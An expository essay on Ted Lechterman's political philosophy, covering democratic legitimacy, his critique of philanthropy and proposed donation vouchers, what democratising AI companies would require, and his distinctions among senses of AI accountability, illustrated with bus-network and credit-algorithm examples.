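# Ted Lechterman on AI, Democratic Legitimacy and Accountability

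## Lechterman's work and the democratic ideas behind it

Theodore (Ted) Lechterman is a political philosopher at IE University in Madrid, where he holds the UNESCO Chair in AI Ethics and Governance. He writes about artificial intelligence and democratic ideals, what technology companies owe the public, and private attempts to solve public problems. In his writing, charitable foundations and language models raise the same concern, that people the public did not choose may end up deciding matters that affect the public.

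### Career and main works

Lechterman studied government at Harvard and earned a doctorate in politics at Princeton in 2016. IE University's profile page, *Theodore Lechterman*, lists four postdoctoral posts after that: Stanford until 2018, Goethe University in Frankfurt until 2019, the Hertie School in Berlin until 2020, and then Oxford, where he was among the first fellows of the Institute for Ethics in AI. He joined IE University in 2022 and became an associate professor in 2026. The UNESCO Chair is a partnership between IE University and the UN's education, science and culture agency, meant to contribute to global standards for AI and support research and training.

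He also works for ethics consultancies. He has been a senior associate at Principia Advisory, a Swiss firm, since 2019, and has led the technology and social impact work of Compass Ethics, an American firm, since 2022. IE University's *Publications* list includes *Digital Ethics for Tech Professionals*, a 2021 training text that he wrote with three colleagues and that Principia co-published. Lechterman also writes about corporate responsibility, including in a 2023 article on when companies may boycott a social media platform. Consulting gives him a close view of how firms make decisions, but it also means that firms of the kind he judges are possible clients.

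Four of Lechterman's works matter most here. His first book, *The Tyranny of Generosity* (published in November 2021 but dated 2022), argues that philanthropy can damage democracy even when donors mean well and get results. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, a 2021 preprint that became a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2022), separates the things people mean when they call for accountable AI. *The Perfect Politician* (2024), a chapter in David Edmonds's collection *AI Morality*, asks whether AI should take political decisions and ends with an imagined AI ruler, the "algocrat". His second book, *Recoding Democracy* (2026), defends representative democracy with selective help from AI, and also the possibility that AI systems could be citizens.

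Polity Press announced *Recoding Democracy* for 26 November 2026, and Wiley-VCH's September trade list, *Neuerscheinungen im Oktober und November 2026* (2026), also places it in November. By early December no table of contents, extract, review or confirmation of its release had surfaced, so the only guide to the book's argument is the publisher's description, which gives Lechterman's conclusions but not his reasoning.

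In *The Tyranny of Generosity and How we Can Tame it*, Lechterman (2022) starts from the institutions that make large gifts possible and shape the donor's choices. Other philosophers who write about giving usually ask what a donor should do: whether there is a duty to give, which causes deserve the money, and how to give well. In an earlier chapter on political theory and the nonprofit sector (abstract on PhilPeople), he argued that people who hold different conceptions of liberal democracy will want different things from charities and associations. *The Perfect Politician* takes the same approach to AI as these earlier works take to giving and nonprofits. Anyone who proposes to improve politics with software already has some view of what politics is for, and Lechterman first identifies that view and states it openly. The rest of his argument therefore relies on a few ideas from democratic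 theory.

### What makes a decision legitimate

A government's decisions bind people who disagree with them. A resident who thinks the new bus network is a waste of money still pays the taxes that fund it. Democratic legitimacy gives such a person good reason to accept the decision anyway, because of how it was made and who made it. Lechterman writes that most contemporary philosophers agree that a well-functioning democracy has more legitimacy than any other system, so its citizens have stronger reasons to endorse and obey the law than people under other systems.

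Legitimacy is therefore different from being right. If a council holds a fair vote and chooses a mediocre bus network, residents who would have chosen better still have reason to go along with it until they can change it. An outsider with no authority might design an excellent network, but its quality alone would not give them the right to impose it.

Philosophers disagree about how much legitimacy depends on how decisions are made and how much it depends on what those decisions do to people. Procedural conditions include whether officials won a fair election, whether they followed the rules, and whether everyone had an equal say. In *Legitimacy*, the Harvard philosopher Applbaum (2019) rejects what he describes as the dominant view, that officials have the right to rule, even if they are unfair or unfit, provided they gained power through procedures that trace back to the consent of the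 governed. He argues that even a government that won power properly lacks legitimacy if it leaves basic rights unprotected, denies some citizens equal political standing, or acts incoherently.

These extra conditions set a minimum standard and do not require a government to find the best policy. Under them, the council could still choose the mediocre bus network, but if it cut off one district because of its residents' religion, it could not defend that decision by pointing to the vote.

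Some writers base legitimacy almost entirely on participation. An Inside Story review of Beth Noveck's book *Reboot* discusses her suggestion that AI might have made better decisions than the planners redesigning public transport in Brazilian and Indonesian cities. The reviewer allows that this may be true but answers that a better route from an algorithm is "still a bus route nobody asked for". On this view, legitimacy comes from citizens taking part and feeling that officials decided with them and not for them. The appeal to feeling is a weakness, because a city could stage a consultation that left everybody feeling heard while the planners ignored every word of it. Those residents would accept the result without having been given a good reason to, and legitimacy in Lechterman's sense requires such a reason.

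Procedural conditions can also be much more specific than "hold an election". According to a review on Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy* page, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders would let courts use AI if the court discloses the AI's role, the criteria of judgment are open, the parties consent and a human can review the outcome. These conditions govern only how the court makes its decision, so a court could meet all four and still reach a wrong verdict.

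### Three conceptions of democracy, and a bus network

Democratic theory offers competing accounts of which procedure legitimacy depends on. In *The Philosophical Challenges of Augmenting Democracy with AI*, Lechterman (2023) names three and links each to a classic text: Joseph Schumpeter's for the elite conception, Robert Dahl's for the aggregative and Joshua Cohen's for the deliberative.

Suppose a city can afford sixty buses. It can run them every few minutes along the main roads, where most people live, or spread them across every district, so that everyone has a stop nearby but the bus comes once an hour.

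On the elite conception, citizens' role is limited to checking the conduct of skilled representatives from time to time. Residents elect a council, the council and its engineers decide on the bus network, and residents who dislike it can vote the council out. Lechterman sets out several serious arguments in defence of elected politicians. Making policy takes knowledge of procedure, skill in negotiation and good judgment, and most people would rather spend their time on something else. Direct participation can also favour residents with more education, leisure or motivation, whereas representatives must compete for everyone's approval and so are, in principle, accountable to all equally, though private money in campaigns works against this. Elections are also an imprecise check, because a resident who hates the bus plan but likes the council's schools has only one vote to cover both.

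On the aggregative conception, the purpose of the system is to satisfy citizens' preferences as far as possible, which means measuring them accurately and combining them fairly. The city would find out what each resident wants and choose the network that best fits those wants. Somebody would still have to decide which method of combining preferences is fair. Suppose the main-road plan would save 70% of residents five minutes a day, but the other 30% would lose their only way of reaching the hospital. A simple count of heads favours the main roads, while a method that gives weight to how much each person stands to lose could well favour the other plan.

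Measuring preferences is no easier. Ticket records don't show the journeys that people in an unserved district would make if they had a bus. Lechterman also worries that some preferences rest on "ignorance, confusion, or hatred". For example, a resident might oppose a bus stop on their street to keep poorer people away, and pure aggregation provides no obvious reason to exclude that preference.

The deliberative conception starts from that problem. Its supporters hold that good decisions come through a public exchange of reasons, and that people work out what they want, and whether it is defensible, partly by having to justify it to others. In the bus case, the city would hold open meetings before anyone voted. Saying "I want a stop outside my door" would persuade few people there. A patient's account of missing treatment might change a commuter's mind, or prompt somebody to propose a third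 plan, with frequent main-road buses and a minibus to the hospital. A vote may still follow, and the result may even be the same as it would have been without the meetings.

Deliberative democrats expect politics to change people's preferences, whereas aggregative democrats take preferences as fixed before politics begins and look for the best way to add them up. Lechterman reports that many philosophers think the point of taking part in politics is to give a considered judgment about justice and the common good, which no record of consumer wants can supply, however detailed.

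Deliberation also has drawbacks. Evening meetings suit people with free evenings, so the worry about education and leisure applies here as much as to direct democracy. The meetings are also temporary. The essay *AI and Democratic Publics*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that prominent research on AI and democracy concentrates on deliberation and on sortition, the random selection of a representative group of citizens, and pays too little attention to the lasting publics that shape how people act together. In the city, these might be tenants' associations and passenger groups that would still exist if the council quietly cut the minibus two years later.

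A city can elect a council, run a survey and hold meetings in the same year. The choice between the conceptions matters when the three produce different answers, for example when survey respondents favour the main roads, people at the meeting favour the hospital route, and the council's engineers want something else. In 2023 Lechterman called each conception controversial and did not choose between them. The description of *Recoding Democracy* suggests that he has since moved towards a mixture, in which elected representatives govern and the people affected by AI systems have fair opportunities for "ongoing and deliberative public oversight" of those systems.

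### Why have democracy at all

The three conceptions concern how a democracy should work, which is a separate question from why anyone should want one. According to the publisher's summary of Chambers's *Contemporary Democratic Theory* (2023), democratic theorists have responded to the erosion of democracy by shifting from analysing its best forms to asking what is valuable about it and whether it is worth saving. Lechterman's discussion of AI relies mainly on two justifications for democracy.

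Instrumentalism about democracy is the view that democracy is justified because it produces better results than other systems. Lechterman lists five things that, on this view, democracies do more reliably than the alternatives: respect human rights, resolve conflicts peacefully, achieve prosperity, moderate inequality and give people what they want. This is a claim about tendencies, so one foolish transport plan does not refute it. It is also a comparison, so its strength depends on the alternatives. An instrumentalist defends an elected council because cities whose voters can dismiss the council tend, over the years, to be better run than cities whose voters cannot.

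Social egalitarianism about democracy is the view that democracy is justified because equal political power is part of living together without hierarchy. On this view, democracy's value does not depend on its results. Suppose a permanent board of transport experts, which no resident can remove, runs a city's buses superbly. A social egalitarian would still object, because the arrangement ranks some members of the city above the rest, as if they were wiser or their interests counted for more. People who regard one another as moral equals cannot accept that ranking, however good the service is.

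Elected councillors also have more power than other residents, so a social egalitarian has to explain why election is different. The natural reply is that every resident has an equal vote in appointing and removing councillors, so residents can collectively take back the extra power.

Either justification can support more than one of the three conceptions. An instrumentalist might favour the elite conception, trusting professionals to get the best results, or the deliberative one, believing that open argument catches mistakes. A social egalitarian could support any of the three, provided that power within it is really equal. There are also other justifications. Chambers gives a chapter to freedom, including the idea of citizens as authors of their own laws. In his 2023 article, Lechterman paired the argument from results with the argument that democracy offers a way to settle disputes about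 who is most competent to rule. For example, residents who will never agree on which engineer is best can still agree to count votes.

All of this assumes that the city decides about its own buses, but Lechterman's works are about cases in which it may not. For example, a donor might offer to pay for the new lines on condition of choosing where they run, a company's software might draw a route map that nobody at the town hall can explain, or an AI system might plan so well that elections begin to look like a waste of time. Lechterman notes in the accountability chapter that some scholars even call accountability the "essence" of democracy, because it lets people who are subject to coercive power constrain it. The question common to all four works combines accountability with legitimacy: who is entitled to decide matters that affect everyone, and who can check them?

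## Judging when donors and companies may decide public matters

Suppose a donor offers to pay for a city's new bus lines in return for choosing the routes. On Lechterman's argument in *The Tyranny of Generosity*, the council should first ask whether justice requires the city to provide this good, then whether citizens collectively authorised the decision, and finally whether the gift turns unequal wealth into unequal political influence. He thinks philanthropy has a proper place in a democracy, so the council may well accept the offer.

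### Essential and discretionary goods

Lechterman uses "public goods" to mean goods that markets fail to provide efficiently, such as art, sport, education and social assistance. Essential public goods are those that every citizen is owed as a matter of justice, because people need them to live as free and equal members of society. His examples are basic education, poverty relief and police protection. Discretionary public goods, which include much art and sport, benefit the public, but justice does not require them. In the bus case, a minibus that takes patients to hospital is probably essential, and a heritage tram along the seafront is discretionary.

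Societies change what they leave to donors, so current practice is a poor guide to what donors should be allowed to decide. In classical Athens, donors often paid for military campaigns, an arrangement that hardly any theorist would defend now.

Lechterman gives two main reasons to welcome private funding of discretionary goods. First, democratic governments tend to fund what majorities want, so people with minority tastes need another way to fund what they value. If only a tenth of residents care about the tram, they can pay for it themselves, and the city becomes more varied. Second, donations support civil society, the associations in which people practise citizenship, form opinions and challenge the government. A passengers' group that depended on a council grant would find it hard to campaign against the council's cuts.

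This leads Lechterman to an unusual view of tax relief. He thinks the case for subsidising a gift to an orchestra is at least as strong as the case for subsidising a gift to a soup kitchen. As Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist at Ohio State University, explains in her 2023 review of the book, he disagrees with critics who want the state to subsidise only gifts that help the worst off, because he thinks society owes that help as a matter of justice and should not leave it to donors' choices. He would not ban the soup kitchen, since a ban could do more harm than the problem it addressed. He wants reliable public funding for essential goods, with private help as a temporary measure until the public service is established.

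### Democratic sovereignty

Lechterman's principle of democratic sovereignty is that "to be fully legitimate, major social outcomes must issue from collectively authorized decisions". A donor violates this principle by deciding alone where a hospital minibus runs, even if the donor picks the best route. Patients depend on the route, but they cannot vote the donor out, and the donor can stop paying for the minibus next year.

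In *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem*, Lechterman (2020) explains more fully why good results do not remedy the violation. He draws on the neo-republican idea that people are unfree when somebody else has the power to interfere with their choices at will, even if that person never uses it. On this view, a slave is unfree even if the owner is kind. A kind donor has a much milder form of the same power, such as deciding who gets help, in what form and for how long. Lechterman adds the social egalitarian complaint about hierarchy, which applies when donors impose their own priorities on people too poor to refuse. A better bus route resolves neither complaint, because both concern the relationship between the donor and the residents. Lechterman accepts that in a dire emergency people may reasonably give up some respect for their freedom and equality in exchange for a better chance of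 survival.

Collective authorisation is harder to define. The council could simply vote to accept the donor's terms. Lechterman raised a version of this problem in his 2023 review of Saunders-Hastings's book on philanthropy. American voters could elect politicians who promise a larger state role in education or health care, but they mostly don't, so someone could claim that they have authorised donors to take on that role. Saunders-Hastings replied that national elections cannot settle the matter, because affected communities do object to philanthropy's role in their schools and hospitals. Large gifts with conditions can also rule out options before the public has discussed them.

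Her answer suggests that the council's vote authorises the donor's plan only if the council had a real choice. Lechterman's 2020 article describes how large American foundations promoted their school reforms partly by offering conditional grants to public schools that were short of money. Those schools agreed, but a school that cannot pay its bills is hardly free to refuse. The council has a much better claim to have made the decision itself if it discusses the bus plan openly and keeps the power to change the routes later.

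### Wealth, influence and vouchers

A gift can leave every official decision with the public and still distort politics. Instead of buses, the donor might fund a think tank that argues for lower public spending. Most people accept that the rich should not be able to buy elections, and Lechterman extends this concern to the organisations that shape opinion between elections, a principle he calls "associational proceduralism". In passages quoted in Capital Research Center's *Philanthropy's Corruption of Politics, and Vice Versa* (2024), he concedes that some influences on public opinion are too obscure to regulate, or that regulating them would do too much moral harm. But professionals in incorporated organisations now do most of the work of civil society, and these organisations tend to respond to their funders.

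Tax deductions increase the imbalance because they give a bigger discount to richer donors, who already have more to give. A deductible gift of 1,000 costs 600 for a donor who pays tax at 40% and 800 for one who pays at 20%.

Lechterman would replace the deduction with vouchers. Every citizen would receive vouchers of equal value and give them to organisations of their choice, which would redeem them for cash. Anyone who wanted to give more could buy extra vouchers at a rising price. Nonprofits raising money for expressive work, such as advocacy, could accept only vouchers, so a rich donor could not avoid the rising price by writing a cheque. In the table, which uses invented prices, each extra voucher is worth 100 to the charity, and the donor pays 100 for the first, 200 for the second, 300 for the third and so on.

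| Extra vouchers bought | Charity receives | Donor pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 5,500 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 505,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | about 5 billion |

At these prices, doubling a large gift roughly quadruples its cost. A billionaire could still outspend a bus driver, but by far less than under the tax deduction, which lets a donor taxed at 40% direct a million to a think tank at a cost of 600,000.

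The scheme would need strict policing, because otherwise a donor could give ten friends 100 each to buy one extra voucher. The charity would get 1,000 and the donor would spend 1,000, whereas buying all ten vouchers alone would cost 5,500. The scheme also covers only donations, so a rich person could still gain influence by buying a newspaper. Lechterman responds to readers who would prefer to reduce inequality of wealth directly. He says that most theories of justice permit some inequality, and that even a just distribution of wealth would leave some people with more to spend on influence.

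### The effective altruist's dilemma

Effective altruism is a movement that urges well-off people to do as much good as they can, guided by evidence. Its supporters have favoured malaria nets, deworming pills and cash transfers, which researchers can test in randomised trials. Lechterman argues, in the 2020 article and again in the book, that these donors face a dilemma. If they pay for nets, they offset the failures of a public health system without repairing it. They may also weaken it, because free services reduce the pressure on the state to provide its own and draw trained staff away from public agencies. If they try to change the institutions, they use foreign money to influence politics in a country whose residents have far less to spend on making their own case.

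The movement's methods are also poorly suited to politics. The philosopher Peter Singer praised an Oxfam campaign that persuaded Ghana's government to spend oil revenue on small farmers, and estimated its one-year return at 580%. Lechterman replies that Oxfam was able to win because it had spent decades building a reputation and local partnerships, which it could not have done if its donors had demanded a good return on every campaign. The 580% would also have been much less impressive if the government had reversed the spending in its next budget.

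Lechterman offers three partial solutions. Donors can treat an aid programme as a trial and hand it over to local authorities if residents approve of it. They can help poor people organise and speak for themselves, although foreign money may make a movement look less legitimate. Or they can limit themselves to opposing other powerful outsiders, such as tobacco companies that advertise in poor countries.

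Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, rejects the prevailing political criticisms of effective altruism, including the charge that it neglects the root causes of suffering. Lechterman's evidence that aid weakens health systems is incomplete. He relies mainly on arguments from development scholars and quotes the charity evaluator GiveWell admitting that it had little sense of how much this effect mattered for a leading malaria charity. His objection to the power donors hold over recipients does not depend on that evidence.

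### Democracies as they are

Saunders-Hastings admires the book but doubts that its principles fit existing democracies. Lechterman defends philanthropy partly as a way around the limits of majority rule, but in many countries wealthy interests have captured the institutions, so the majority doesn't rule. This also weakens his case against donors. If citizens already have little control over their schools, a donor who pays for one may not take much control away from them, and working together on a voluntary project might give them more of a say than their government does.

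In his published reply, Lechterman argues that a country should not abolish an otherwise justified subsidy for giving because of a temporary defect, just as it would not abolish its courts' power to strike down laws because judges had overused it for a few years. He adds that subsidies help keep civil society independent where governments are turning authoritarian, and that his vouchers would reduce the inequality that worries Saunders-Hastings.

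The comparison works only if the defects are temporary. In a later article on corporate boycotts, Lechterman and his co-authors cite research by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page showing that American business interests have more influence over public affairs than ordinary citizens or mass-membership groups. If this imbalance lasts, the argument from majority rule is much weaker in the United States, and the case for subsidies has to rest on civil society and the vouchers.

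Her other objection concerns the line between essential and discretionary goods. Schooling includes both, so a donor might be free to buy the newest textbooks but not to fund teacher training or school buses. Nobody could sort such a list without a theory of what justice requires. Education is also partly a positional good, meaning its value to one child depends on how much other children have, so extra lessons for some pupils can leave others worse off.

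Lechterman largely concedes this, and agrees that his principles can't be put into practice without a fuller account of the decent minimum a society owes its members. In the meantime, he would judge each service by its connection to basic rights rather than close whole sectors to donors. That is sensible, but it leaves the hardest cases to theorists who disagree. In a chapter on the philosopher David Miller, for example, Patten counts fewer goods as essential than Miller does, but holds that justice requires the state to support more of the discretionary ones. On that view, the heritage tram might have a claim on public money.

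### Can generosity tyrannise?

*In Defense of Generosity*, a review in Law & Liberty, objects to the title of Lechterman's book, *The Tyranny of Generosity*. For Aristotle, generosity is the virtue of giving the right things to the right people for the right reasons, while a tyrant disregards the common interest. The reviewer concludes that "generosity cannot tyrannize" and that a gift made to gain power was never generous.

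The reviewer accepts, however, that Lechterman's real subject is philanthropy, meaning the transfer of private resources to public purposes. His argument does not depend on the donor's motives, because patients who rely on the donor's minibus have no say over it whatever those motives are.

The reviewer also argues that people are unequal in many ways, and that nobody proposes to shorten tall people because they are more likely to become chief executives. But the state subsidises large gifts through tax deductions, and it does not subsidise height. The complaint about liberty is more serious. Only a state could impose the voucher scheme, which would prevent citizens from putting cash in a campaign group's collecting tin. Lechterman has to show that the gain in equality justifies this restriction, and that donors would not respond in ways that defeat the scheme.

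Not all conservatives share the reviewer's hostility. Michael Hartmann, who wrote the Capital Research Center profile, urges conservatives and populists to take the book seriously. He points out that conservatives have usually welcomed vouchers in other fields, such as education.

### When companies stand in for governments

In his reply to Saunders-Hastings, Lechterman writes that democratic requirements can pass to private actors that operate in place of governments. A powerful foundation might meet those requirements by giving people affected by its decisions effective opportunities for input and oversight. It must also treat its role as temporary and avoid delaying progress towards proper democratic government. This idea best connects his work on donors with AI companies. He was writing about philanthropy, but the reasoning does not depend on the actor being a charity.

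Suppose an AI company offers free tutoring software to a school district that cannot hire enough teachers. Basic education is an essential good, and the company can withdraw the software or change overnight what it teaches. Lechterman's principle implies that the company owes pupils, parents and teachers a real say in how the software works, and that it should help the district become independent of the company.

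There are reasons to trust a company less than a foundation in this role. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on social media, mainly Facebook, to protest hateful and false content. Lechterman, Jenkins and Strawser, in *#StopHateForProfit and the Ethics of Boycotting by Corporations*, judged the cause serious but doubted that a one-month boycott could succeed, since most of Facebook's advertising revenue came from small businesses. They hold that a company should boycott only for a cause of critical moral importance, and only after discussion has failed. The boycott must also have a high chance of success, strictly limit harm to bystanders and make clear public demands.

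Some of these conditions are stricter than those they set for individuals, because companies have far more money than citizens and a major employer can extract concessions by threatening to leave. Executives can also take a political position without consulting staff or shareholders, which makes it unclear whom the company speaks for. The public often cannot tell whether a company's stated principles are sincere or serve its business. The same concerns would apply if the tutoring company lobbied for changes to education law. Lechterman and colleagues still think boycotts can be a duty, as many people believe they were against apartheid South Africa. They disclose that Compass Ethics, for which all three do contract work, has advised organisations on social media advertising and activism.

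### What democratising AI requires

According to the publisher's description of *Recoding Democracy*, Lechterman wants continuing public oversight and thinks that neither wider access to AI products nor consultation on terms the companies set democratises AI. He had already written in 2023 that wider access and more popular input may be valuable in themselves, yet leave undemocratic conditions in place or even reinforce them. If a company gave every child free tutoring, for instance, its power over schools would increase.

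Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, are more hopeful about what companies can do. Their Democracy Levels framework measures how much power an organisation has handed to a democratic process, such as a panel of randomly selected citizens. An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions.

| Level | How the decision is made |
|---|---|
| L0 | The company decides alone. |
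| L1 | A public process gives advice, and the company does what it likes with it. |
| L2 | The process produces a complete decision, which the company can amend or veto only on grounds or by a procedure set in advance. |
| L3 | The decision binds the company, provided that it is feasible. |
| L4 | Binding processes start automatically when a set condition arises, such as the release of a new model. |
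| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place. |

By this measure, companies have not gone far. Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for a chatbot, used the results to train a research model, and later used one of the principles to train a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues rate that exercise at about L1 and Meta's public forums on AI at L1. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 when it rules on individual posts, but Meta did not design it to represent the public.

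L1 is close to what Lechterman rejects, because the company chooses the question and the timing and can ignore the answer. At L3 the decision is binding, but the company still chooses when to ask. L4 is the first level at which oversight continues without a new invitation. Somebody still has to decide whom the panel represents, and a panel of Americans would not give a pupil in Spain any say over the tutor.

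Ovadya and colleagues respond to the objection that governments should simply regulate AI by arguing that companies know more about their systems and can act faster, and that AI crosses borders. They also suggest that industry could test democratic methods which governments later adopt. Lechterman could accept this as a trial that ends in a handover to government, like the aid programmes in his 2020 article, but hardly as a permanent substitute for public authority.

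In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley worries about too much majority control. He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where residents vote on every new building. The Muslims would probably never get their mosque. He calls this homogenising democracy and contrasts it with pluralist democracy, which gives people control over how the state governs them but does not let a majority impose its way of life on everyone. He sees no injustice in private chatbots that depart from majority opinion, and would like different communities to have powerful models of their own. But he accepts democratic control where AI concentrates power or creates grave risks.

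Masley also quotes an interview in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, recalls Google's attempt at an outside ethics board. Its nine members had no legal power to block a technology and saw only what the company showed them. The board collapsed within a week, after protests over a conservative member led others to resign, and the company lost interest. Oversight that exists only because a company wants it can end as soon as the company changes its mind. The episode also shows how hard it is for a company's staff and supporters to share power with people whose views offend them.

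Lechterman and Masley disagree less than their language suggests. Lechterman values philanthropy partly because it protects minorities from the majority's tastes, and a chatbot that a religious group builds for its own members fits that argument well. The tutor is different if it is a child's only mathematics teacher, because the family cannot simply choose another product. Even then, Masley's mosque example is a reason to protect minority pupils from a majority that wants the tutor to teach its religion. A general-purpose chatbot is the harder case, because it may be optional now but could become something people need to find work, see a doctor or deal with the state.

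## Judging whether an AI system is accountable

People who depend on an AI system they did not choose usually want somebody to answer for what it does. Suppose a bank turns down a loan applicant because an algorithm gave her a low credit rating. She says the bank should be accountable, and the bank says it already is, because its managers review the algorithm every quarter. They mean different things by "accountable". In his *Oxford Handbook* chapter, Lechterman separates these senses and explains why people so often fail to get an account of what an AI system has done. His argument can be used as a four-step procedure: deciding which sense of accountability is relevant, setting the terms of the account, finding out whether anyone can give it, and choosing a remedy.

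### Which sense is at stake

Two of the senses come from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Forensic accountability means being answerable for a past harm or wrong under general moral or legal standards. A man who plays loud music at night is accountable in this sense to the neighbours he keeps awake, although he has no agreement with them. Agent accountability means that someone who has been given a task or power must report to whoever delegated it, on the terms of that relationship. An employee must report to an employer even when nobody has done anything wrong, so that the employer can compare the work with the contract.

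Accountability can also be a virtue, a settled disposition to welcome scrutiny, answer for one's conduct and correct one's failures. People often mean this when they ask technology companies to be "more accountable". This sense is nearly the opposite of the forensic one, since calling a company accountable for a disaster blames it, while calling it an accountable company praises it.

Lechterman illustrates the confusion with the World Bank. The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane reported that the Bank is remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Its defenders mean agent accountability and its critics mean forensic accountability, but neither side says so, and the disagreement is never resolved. Villagers who lost their land to a dam would gain nothing from learning that the Bank sends its member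 governments excellent reports. Likewise, the loan applicant would gain nothing from learning about the lender's quarterly review.

Philosophers also disagree about whether software itself can be accountable. On one prominent view, only someone responsible for an outcome can be accountable for it. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued instead that AI can be accountable without being responsible, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Helen Nissenbaum held that people can be accountable for things they are not to blame for, such as what their subordinates or machines do. Nissenbaum's view is more useful to the applicant, who needs a person or an organisation to answer her, because deleting the algorithm would not explain or reverse the refusal.

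### Fixing the terms

Lechterman sets two conditions for accountability. The parties must broadly agree on who owes an account to whom, for what and by what standard, and whoever owes the account must be able to give it. An accountability gap is a systematic failure to meet either condition.

Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi give a more detailed checklist in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*. They define accountability as answerability, meaning that an agent must justify its conduct to a forum, which can question the agent and pass judgement. This requires both sides to recognise the forum's authority, the agent to be open to questioning, and the scrutiny to limit the agent's power. They break the relationship into seven features and apply them to a bank loan.

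| Feature | Question | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What for? | Granting a loan |
| Range | About what? | The algorithm that evaluates creditworthiness |
| Agent | Who? | The bank |
| Forum | To whom? | The customer |
| Standard | According to what? | Whether the data are discriminatory |
| Process | How? | The customer requests an explanation |
| Implications | What follows? | The bank may revise its decision |

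The last two rows add to Lechterman's list, because agreeing that the bank owes the customer an account does little good if she can't ask for it and the answer has no consequences. But Lechterman's distinction between the senses of accountability reveals a problem that the checklist can miss. Novelli and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the forum is also the party that delegated the task. That isn't true in their own example, where the customer delegated nothing to the bank's algorithm. Her complaint is therefore forensic, and a bank that named its own managers as the forum could fill in every row and still owe her an answer.

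Novelli and colleagues also distinguish four goals of accountability. Compliance binds the agent to standards, report means recording and explaining conduct, oversight means examining the evidence, and enforcement attaches consequences. Policymakers tend to stress some goals and neglect others. Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022) explain why that can be dangerous in *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies*. Giving an explanation and facing the consequences are separate, and often fall to different people. A company that publishes a lot about its systems may distract from the fact that nobody can hold it responsible for harm.

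### Whether anyone can give the account

AI spreads decisions across many people and machines. A credit model may combine data from several firms, open-source code, and the work of people who labelled the data or tested the software. Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands". Sometimes contributions are hard to trace because the contributors kept poor records, which better rules could fix. In other cases the contributions are so intertwined that nobody could separate them. Most modern products have this problem to some degree, but with AI some of the contributors are not human, and the system may act in ways that its designers did not foresee. Lechterman adds that AI must be accountable to its designers and operators before it can realistically be accountable to anyone else.

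Opacity is a separate obstacle, and it can have commercial or technical causes. In 2016 a civil society organisation revealed that American judges were using a biased sentencing tool whose criteria they did not understand, partly because the method was proprietary. Deep learning can also make a system opaque, because it produces innumerable settings whose meaning may be impossible to know.

Even a good technical explanation of a decision may not justify it. Porter and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends insulin. Someone can describe what it recommended, explain what the insulin did to the patient's glucose, or justify the prescription by saying that simpler treatments had failed. Techniques for explaining AI help people describe what a system did and give an approximate account of the causes. Only the people who built or used the system can justify the decision, and they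 may be tempted to use technical data to avoid doing so.

Finally, people disagree about the standards, such as whether an algorithm may reproduce existing inequalities as long as it doesn't worsen them, or must counteract them. One study had counted 84 sets of ethical principles for AI by 2019, and Lechterman warns that a surplus of standards lets companies choose whichever burdens them least. Novelli and colleagues describe the related problem of "many eyes", in which several forums judge the same conduct by different criteria and procedures accumulate.

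### Choosing a remedy

Lechterman opposes banning AI from whole fields such as defence or medicine. A ban on military AI would cover software that plans supply deliveries as well as weapons that choose their own targets, and rival states might keep developing the weapons in secret. Bans also harm people whom the technology would have helped. Car accidents kill about 36,000 people a year in the United States, and anyone a self-driving car would have saved has a powerful objection to delay. He accepts that narrower measures, such as San Francisco's temporary ban on facial recognition, may be justified.

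Lechterman also doubts that one set of rules could suit all AI. The legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency to approve algorithms, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Lechterman objects that software for composing music poses no obvious threat to health, safety or equality, and doesn't need the same supervision as software that advises judges. He would vary the rules according to whether people can avoid the system, how much is at stake, whether it could harm third parties, how closely humans supervise it and how much competition there is.

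Transparency has limits too. Publishing everything could expose personal data or trade secrets, and readers may not understand what they see. When Reddit released the code that moderated its content, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it. Where an explanation is essential, as in criminal sentencing, Lechterman thinks it may be wiser to restrict the use of AI than to require that it be explainable. Elsewhere he recommends careful records, a clear division of duties, checks that a program matches its specification, and impact assessments, in which developers forecast the harm a system might do and propose ways to reduce it.

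Keeping a human in charge of each decision can help, but people trust machines too readily, and the human in charge is rarely the one who suffers from a mistake.

The last proposal he criticises would make technology professionals responsible for the ethics of their products. More attentive engineers might have stopped Google's photo software from labelling Black people as gorillas. But many ethical questions are beyond engineers' expertise, and some are beyond their authority, because they call for input from the communities affected and fair public deliberation. He would instead train professionals to notice dilemmas and flag them for others to decide. Flagging a problem achieves little unless those others have the power to act on it, and the chapter is vague about who they are, mentioning academic experts, civil society and experiments in civic engagement.

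### The credit-rating algorithm

Lechterman gives the example of an algorithm whose designers want to widen access to credit, curb loan officers' whims and reduce defaults. It does all of this but may still treat some people unfairly. Suppose loan officers used to approve 600 of every 1,000 applicants, and 60 of those borrowers defaulted. The algorithm approves 700, of whom 49 default, so the default rate falls from 10% to 7%. It also marks down people who have moved house often, because on average they default more. It would therefore mark down the applicant from the start of this section, a nurse who has worked in five cities and never missed a payment.

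The nurse's complaint is forensic, so the bank cannot answer it by showing that its managers are satisfied. Even if the bank bought the algorithm from a supplier, it made the decision, so it owes her an account of why it refused her, not of the overall default rate. Choosing the standard for judging the algorithm is harder. The algorithm does well if judged by its designers' intentions or its results, but it may not if judged by how it treated her, because it ignored her own record in favour of other people's. Lechterman notes that moral theories give different weight to intentions, actions and results, and the nurse and the bank may never agree on which matters most.

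The bank can probably give part of the account. Good records would show where the address data came from, and a technical tool might show that the data counted heavily against her. Neither would show that it was fair to use the data.

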